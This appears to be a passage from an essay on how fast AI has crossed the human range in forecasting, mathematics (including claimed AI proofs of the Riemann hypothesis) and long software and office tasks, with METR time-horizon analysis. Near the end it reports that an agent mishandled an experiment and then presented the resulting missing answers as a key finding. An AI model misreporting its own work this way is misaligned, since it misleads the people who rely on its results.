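The last figure, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. As with AlphaGo, earlier results gave little warning of this. Up to mid-2025 the bots showed no sign of catching up, but within a year they had almost closed the gap.

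Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer 2026, compared with nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so only the best AI systems had caught up. In the spring contest, the professionals had three days per question and could see one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half.

AI ranked even higher in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a bot run by Metaculus came 37th of 551 in summer 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places shortly before the summer 2026 contest ended. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that bots finished first and second in September. No AI had won before. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that build these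 bots, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

The Cup probably favours contestants who answer many questions. All 36 people who finished ahead of the Metaculus bot in 2025 were among the 51 contestants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Bots can answer that many with little effort, so the team contest is a better test of accuracy.

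A benchmark called ForecastBench shows a similar trend. It compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead. Their Brier score, the average squared error of their probabilities, was 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model. Always answering 50% would give 0.25. It also noted that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a likely tie.

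Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its main objection is reasonable. Many ForecastBench questions come with a market price, and an AI can do well by staying close to it. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably did better. Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead no longer exists.

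Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI has caught up on traditional forecasting questions and estimates that general models like ChatGPT are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. He thinks it is still unclear how well AI answers other types of question, such as what would happen to the stock market if a particular party won an election.

### Why dates are easier to measure than distances

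On the lab's single scale, domain experts score 1.99 units above average people, and top performers score 1.99 units above domain experts. The equality of these gaps depends on the choice of scale. If every capability C is replaced with e<sup>C</sup>, the three groups score 1.7, 12.7 and 92.8, and the second gap is more than seven times as large as the first. The dates on which models passed each group stay the same, because the change doesn't affect the order of models and groups.

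Forecasts don't have this advantage. A straight line through the dates for average people and domain experts reaches top performers in October 2027 on the original scale, but not until 2043 on the stretched one. Past progress curves upwards on the stretched scale, so a forecaster would probably not draw a straight line there. But progress may not continue in a straight line on the original scale either.

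*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that distances on the index depend on the choice of a logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the scores just as well but give different distances. Some human abilities have natural units. For example, a sprinter who runs 100 metres in ten seconds is twice as fast as one who takes twenty. Mathematics scores don't measure ability in such units, so a student with six correct answers is not 50% better at mathematics than one with four.

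In chess, the odds of winning are a meaningful unit because winning is the point of the game, whereas answering benchmark questions is only a sign of the ability we care about. Alexander described a related problem with forecasting in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). A high rate of correct predictions doesn't show skill if the questions were easy, so forecasters can only be compared with one another. The resulting numbers can mislead, as when the superforecasters' published ForecastBench index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference point had moved, although their underlying score had not changed since July 2024.

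The choice of benchmarks affects the dates as well as the distances, as the eight missing ones show, and it can also affect the apparent speed of progress. Developers design new benchmarks to separate the latest models, and the benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as the older ones. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and reasoning in several steps, which are the strengths of models trained to reason at length. The index shows progress speeding up in mid-2024, shortly before such models appeared, but some of that acceleration may come from the new benchmarks. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because better models and new benchmarks arrived at about the same time.

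A crossing date therefore applies only to a particular group of people and set of tasks. Yudkowsky's chart also depicts distances, and two scales can rank every person and model in the same order but put the village idiot at very different distances from Einstein. We could instead measure the human range by how long AI takes to cross it, since months are real units. But, as with chess programs, that time would also depend on developers' effort and hardware.

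## Mathematics from failed arithmetic to solved open problems

In 2020 the best language model could not reliably add two four-digit numbers. By the end of 2026, language models had settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the most famous one in mathematics. Mathematics is therefore the strongest case for the claim that AI crosses the human range quickly.

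Ordinary software has always been good at arithmetic, but GPT-3 had to learn it from text. Brown and colleagues showed it some solved examples, then asked questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" It got every two-digit addition right, but only about 80% of three-digit, 26% of four-digit and 9% of five-digit additions. A child who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length, so GPT-3 had not fully learned the method.

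In October 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps each. A version of GPT-3 trained on such problems solved about a third of them. The score rose to about 55% when the model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a second model picked the most promising one. GPT-4 reached 92% in March 2023.

MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school competitions, is harder. When it came out in March 2021, the best model scored 7%, compared with 40% for the PhD student and 90% for the Olympiad medallist whose scores the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab later used. Professional forecasters commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected the best score in June 2022 to be 13%. That month Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, scored 50%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored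 95% in September 2024.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points, enough for silver but one point short of gold. Unlike the contestants, they had people translate the problems into a formal language, and they took up to three days on some solutions. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. These models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the time limit. About a tenth of the contestants also won gold, and a few of them got full marks.

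### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky had a bet on this result with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. The bet came out of an online debate published as *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss takeoff speeds* (2021). Christiano expected AI to transform the world through fast but fairly continuous progress, with a slightly worse version of each ability arriving before the good one. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps. They looked for a prediction they disagreed about that could be checked within a few years.

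Christiano wrote out the terms in February 2022. The question was whether an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad could win gold there under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano also gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. They counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases they counted problem 3 as the hardest.

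Yudkowsky and Christiano bet their reputations, not money. Yudkowsky had given gold a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano had given it 8%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log<sub>2</sub>(16/8) = 1 bit of credit as a forecaster. Without one, Christiano would have earned only log<sub>2</sub>(92/84) = 0.13 bits, because both men thought gold unlikely.

Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, at the last Olympiad it covered. Christiano's second prediction narrowly held up. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but problem 3 was the one that counted under the rule that year, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. In 2025 neither gold-winning model solved problem 6.

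The outcome of the bet is evidence that progress was faster than Christiano expected, but not much evidence about whether it was sudden. A silver medal, one point short of gold, came a year before the gold, and MATH scores had been climbing since 2022. By late 2024, anyone who followed these results would have thought gold likely. Christiano had expected this kind of path, but a less steep one. Still, he had written beforehand that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, since an early gold would suggest that concentrated engineering effort mattered more than the steady growth of models.

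### Open problems in 2026

Unlike a contest problem, which a strong student can solve in an hour or two, an open problem may have no solution that anyone can find. For a long time, language models contributed little to open problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the change to May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

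Other results followed within months. On 19 July, Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when polynomial functions can be reversed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had given it the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 results at once.

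Some announced results had errors or were not new. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) notes that 14 of 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems tracked by the mathematician Terence Tao were already in earlier papers. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers within a day because of a sign error. In about 38 of 290 cases, the computer-checked file that came with a paper did not state the paper's theorem.

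### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

The sum converges when s is a complex number with real part above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

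The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the standard formula for estimating that number is off by at most about 1.1 million. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis and had published many theorems that assumed it.

In August 2026, someone at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported that it found a weaker result. Mathematicians already knew that at least 41.6% of the zeros in question lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Anthropic also did not expect the method to lead to a full proof. In October, an AI produced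 a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which keeps the zeros a fixed distance away from the line where the real part is 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have since worked through that proof.

Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. The proof also covers a larger family, the Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

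Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) describes a research log that runs from 6 October to 16 November. Mathematicians had proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler number system decades ago, and one of those proofs relies on a function that repeats the same zeros many times. Nobody knew how to get this repetition with ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge chose the direction, starting from the simpler setting, and Claude proposed a long chain of constructions called theta lifts that supplied the missing repetition. Alpöge wrote that Claude was far ahead of him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

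No person has read the whole proof. An attempt to write it out in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". He instead released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions and proofs so that a small program, the kernel, can check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Mathematicians can therefore accept the proof without trusting Claude or following its reasoning, as long as they trust the kernel and are sure that the theorem in the code is the one they care about.

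The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the release, certified the proof on four grounds:

1. **The statement is right.** The definition of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had examined it long before.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same exported file.
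3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with Mathlib's definition and found them identical. This rules out the fault in OpenAI's October files.
4. **The steps are valid.** Several kernels, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the tests. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the code consists of 175,187 files and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. One kernel took 28 minutes to check all the files, and another took just over three minutes. Claude wrote the faster kernel under human supervision, but the verdict doesn't depend on it because kernels that people wrote reached the same result.

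### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December Anthropic published a result in which people had a much smaller part. It concerns linear operators, rules that turn each vector into another vector and respect addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In a space with complex coordinates and finitely many dimensions (two or more), every operator maps some line into itself, so it has an invariant subspace besides the trivial ones, zero and the whole space. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that invariant subspaces let mathematicians break a complicated operator into simpler pieces.

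In infinitely many dimensions the line may not exist. For example, one operator shifts a sequence one place to the right, so that (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …) becomes (0, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …). It maps no line into itself, but the sequences that begin with 0 form an invariant subspace. For decades mathematicians asked whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space most like ordinary geometry, has a closed invariant subspace. A closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence in it. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no such subspace on more general spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles.

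Claude's paper is five pages long and constructs an operator on a Hilbert space with no such subspace, so the answer is no. An internal research model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The Lean version has fewer than 4,000 lines. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version from scratch, ran it through three kernels and confirmed that the code was about Hilbert spaces, not a more general kind of space. The result contradicts two 2023 papers, one by Enflo, that claimed to prove the opposite. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of the construction.

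### How long the crossing took

The crossing time depends on where we put the two ends.

| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| STUDENT solves school algebra problems (1964) | Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | about 62 years |
| GPT-3's arithmetic (May 2020) | Riemann hypothesis | 6 years 6 months |
| GPT-3's arithmetic | Olympiad gold (July 2025) | 5 years 2 months |
| Above a PhD student on MATH (June 2022) | Above an Olympiad medallist on MATH (September 2024) | 2 years 3 months |
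| Olympiad gold | Riemann hypothesis | 1 year 4 months |

STUDENT, a program Daniel Bobrow wrote at MIT, could solve algebra problems phrased in simple, rigid English. By the measure that gave chess a crossing time of 49 years, mathematics therefore took even longer. But STUDENT could do nothing else, and nobody improved it into a better mathematician, so GPT-3 is a better starting point for judging how fast the current approach has moved. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, says that AI could not reliably add two numbers in 2023. Starting from that later date would make the crossing just over three years.

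The crossing took six and a half years, or about 340 weeks, so Yudkowsky's bold prediction of "weeks or hours" is far off, even for the fastest stretch in the table. But chess programs took more than seven times as long, and a person who starts with sums at six needs about twenty years to become a research mathematician.

The end point is open to argument too. Olympiad gold is too early, because the contestants are teenagers and a few of them did better. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks like a safe sign of having passed the best humans, who had tried for 167 years, but Alpöge's part in it makes it less clear-cut. There may also be a human proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and had shown months earlier to other mathematicians, who are still working through it. The invariant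 subspace result has neither complication and came only twelve days later, so using it instead hardly changes the crossing time.

Few people predicted the last stretch of progress. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, superforecasters gave a 10% probability that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. As in Go, people in practice had much less than six years of warning.

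Yudkowsky wrote after the announcement that the hypothesis had been the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Bostrom had imagined a machine that turned the solar system into computing hardware in order to prove it, and Alexander had used it to mark the first month of a hard takeoff. The actual proof took far less hardware than Bostrom's machine used, and the model that found it had not jumped to that ability from the level of a cow. Proving the hypothesis took less general ability than Bostrom or Alexander had supposed, so the proof is a weaker warning of dangerous AI than Yudkowsky thought, though it is still a sign of very fast progress.

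### Problems that are still open

Four of the seven Millennium problems remained open in late November 2026:

- **P versus NP**, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.
- **The Hodge conjecture**, about the shapes that systems of polynomial equations define.
- **The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture**, about elliptic curves.
- **The "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem**, about the theory behind the forces inside atomic nuclei.

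OpenAI has published partial results on the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Current models haven't solved these problems, so they still have room to improve, but this doesn't show that they are worse than the best mathematicians, who haven't solved them either.

Even within mathematics, AI's lead over people is uneven, as the search for high-rank elliptic curves shows. An example of an elliptic curve is y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution in fractions, and similar steps give infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to start this process. This curve has rank 1, and nobody knows whether there is a limit to how high ranks can be. In *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*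 (November 2026), Quanta Magazine reported that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. AI made quick progress with his technique, but it didn't find a better one or determine whether ranks have a limit.

### Is mathematics a special case?

Unlike in most subjects, a program can check answers in mathematics, so a developer can reward a model for millions of correct answers without paying anyone to mark them. A program can also check mathematics that no one can follow, whereas nobody would have reason to believe 250,000 pages of equally impenetrable legal advice or medical theory. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so a model can try ideas as fast as its hardware allows. These are good reasons not to expect equally fast progress in every subject.

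Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation. Chess programs always had it, since the rules determine who has won, and they still took half a century to beat the best players. The models that won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad wrote their proofs in English, which people had to mark. A checker also only rejects bad ideas, so the model still has to come up with good ones. There are endlessly many valid proofs of useless statements, and a model that proves a famous theorem in five pages has found an argument that mathematicians had missed.

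Some critics think the checkable part is not what matters. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the aim of mathematics is to answer "why?", and that the Riemann proof doesn't. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share a real proof and learn from it. By that standard AI has not yet passed the best mathematicians on the Riemann hypothesis, but the standard doesn't rule out all of AI's recent results. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results from November by how well people have digested them. Three mathematicians wrote a readable proof of the first, on the equations for a fluid without friction, with heavy help from AI. The five-page paper on invariant subspaces is readable too.

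The objection is stronger against the generality claim than against the fast-crossing claim. Crossing time is defined for one task at a time, and AI crossed the human range in mathematics within a few years, whatever made that possible. But as Williams points out, a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, where no program can check the plan and the guests may change their minds.

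## Long tasks and paid work

A mathematics contest problem takes an hour or two, but much paid work consists of projects that last days or weeks. Critics often say that language models are weak at long tasks, so a model can pass a professional exam and still be unable to do the job. If this weakness were permanent, it would be strong evidence against the generality claim, because nearly every occupation involves long tasks.

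METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, uses a "time horizon" to measure how well they handle long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A few examples show the range:

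| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a mistake in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster | 8 hours |

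The measurement has four steps:

1. **Time people on the tasks.** METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.
2. **Run the model.** It attempts each task about eight times, using software tools, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
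3. **Fit a curve.** The curve gives the model's probability of success on a task that takes people a time t:

   p = σ(β(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t))

σ is the same S-shaped function that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. A computer finds the values of h and β that best match the results.
4. **Read off the horizon.** When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

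The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average at about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 1.8.

AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours.

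### From two seconds to a working week

The time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from two seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to about 110 minutes for the reasoning model o3, in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated that if this continued, models would reach a horizon of one month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

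Progress then sped up. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI models would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative.

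The interval around that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May the group warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results on the enlarged set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

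At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, o3's 110 minutes would have grown to only about ten hours by September 2026. The new pace is tenfold growth per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, had already reported that pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a large part of their computing power on reinforcement learning, but it had not slowed by November.

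The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore extend its time horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

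The human times also come from people who are new to the project, like freelancers or recent hires. When METR tried real repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio holds for longer work, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an experienced insider two to eight hours.

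### What a fifty-fold gap means

METR has also estimated horizons for other kinds of work, using published benchmark scores and rougher estimates of how long the tasks take people. The figures are from 2025.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
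| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | measured differently | about 20 months |

In 2025 a model could do an hour or two of programming but only a minute or two of clicking through menus. Inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined for one computer-use benchmark, so part of the gap had little to do with length or planning.

A fifty-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, computer use would reach the 2025 level for programming in less than two years. OpenAI's results since then are consistent with rapid progress. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use, with tasks that took the model about 40 minutes each. If a domain improved as slowly as Tesla's software, the same gap would take more than nine years to close. Models with uneven abilities could therefore cross the human range quickly in most domains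 only if their weak abilities also improve quickly.

Time predicts difficulty when a longer task has more places to go wrong, so in some domains the time horizon isn't a meaningful measure. When models answer questions about videos, for example, their success hardly depends on the video's length, presumably because questions about an hour of film don't require more steps of reasoning than questions about two minutes.

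### Do errors compound?

A simple explanation for weakness at long tasks is that errors accumulate. Suppose a model has a constant probability of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. If it succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks, it will succeed at 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%, of eight-hour tasks.

In general, a constant failure rate λ gives

p = e<sup>−λt</sup>

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that compounding steps imply an exponential curve of this kind rather than METR's S-shaped one. The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, because adding that much time to a task halves the probability of success. The 50% horizon is ln(2)/λ and the 80% horizon is ln(1.25)/λ, so the second is always about 32% of the first. A 99% horizon would be only one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. On this model, if a user can accept at most one failure in a hundred, an agent that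 completes half of all week-long tasks could be trusted only with tasks of about 35 minutes.

The model also helps explain how horizons can grow so fast. An agent that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 6.6 hours. If it learned to catch and repair nine out of ten of its fatal mistakes, it would succeed at 99% of one-hour tasks. That would be a modest gain on a benchmark of such tasks, but the agent's horizon would rise to 69 hours.

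Some evidence suggests that models did improve in this way. Kwa and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of the 31 failed attempts they examined. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. It gave up too early more often than GPT-4, in 16 cases compared with 8, although the tasks it failed were also harder.

But the failure rate doesn't seem to be constant from task to task. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate would make them only three times shorter. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025), rather than the 44 minutes a constant rate would give.

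The table compares the two curves for a model with a two-hour horizon, using METR's average slope of 0.6.

| Length of task | Success on METR's curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

Real models thus fail at more short tasks than the simple model predicts and succeed at more long ones, probably because they are reliable at some kinds of task and hopeless at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same failure rate per hour, fewer than one in ten would give the same result across six attempts.

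Such a mixture can make predictions from short tasks badly wrong. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each hour without failing on half of its tasks, and a 50% chance on the other half, its average success rate on one-hour tasks is 74.5%. Assuming that rate applies to every hour of every task gives a prediction of 0.745<sup>8</sup>, or 9%, for eight-hour tasks, but the true figure is 46%, nearly all of it from the first kind of task. The risk of failure may still compound over time within each kind.

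People also do worse at longer tasks. A contributor to the discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimated that, by the time of Claude Opus 4.5, a model's success rate fell no more steeply as tasks got longer than that of the people METR had timed. If that is right, recent models have no special weakness on METR's longer tasks, and the remaining question is which tasks METR left out.

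### Work without automatic marking

A program could score every task in METR's original set. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks of a minute or more for "messiness", based on features such as limited resources and a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But success rates rose at a similar pace on both.

The November 2026 update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which doesn't take long.

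*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives figures on how OpenAI's employees use agents. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. A single time horizon for "research" would hide differences between tasks, because the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

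In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these figures and similar ones from Google to dispute METR's chart. He used the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the time horizons the chart would imply for them. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He put OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes.

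Naam is right that a horizon measured on tidy tasks doesn't carry over to ordinary work, and METR itself warns against reading it that way. But the size of his ratio is doubtful. As he discusses, some real requests are impossible. If a fifth of them can't be done by anyone, no agent will reach 80% success even on the shortest tasks. The human times also depend on who does the tasks. If OpenAI based them on how long its own staff would need, the difference in speed between insiders and newcomers could account for a factor of 5 to 18 in the ratio.

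The 80% figure is also a poor guide to what agents can do at all. If an agent had a constant failure rate per minute and completed 46% of three-hour tasks, its 80% horizon would be about 52 minutes rather than 12. OpenAI's agents evidently fail at many short tasks and complete many long ones, which fits a mixture of strong and weak skills much better than an inability to work for long periods.

### Paid projects and office work

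In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on its employees' work, including planning research, designing graphics and analysing data. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

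Some failures were errors of judgment in otherwise competent work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

A second round followed in November. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

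A model can easily average 82% without finishing any tasks. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each with 82% probability, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. The result also partly reflects how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. It had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and it now partly automates that step. When a test drops each task that models master, only tasks they haven't mastered remain.

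*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, across 23 fields, that clients had paid freelancers to do. People judged the best agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects. A reader of the article by Hong and colleagues pointed out that 45.6% of the failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

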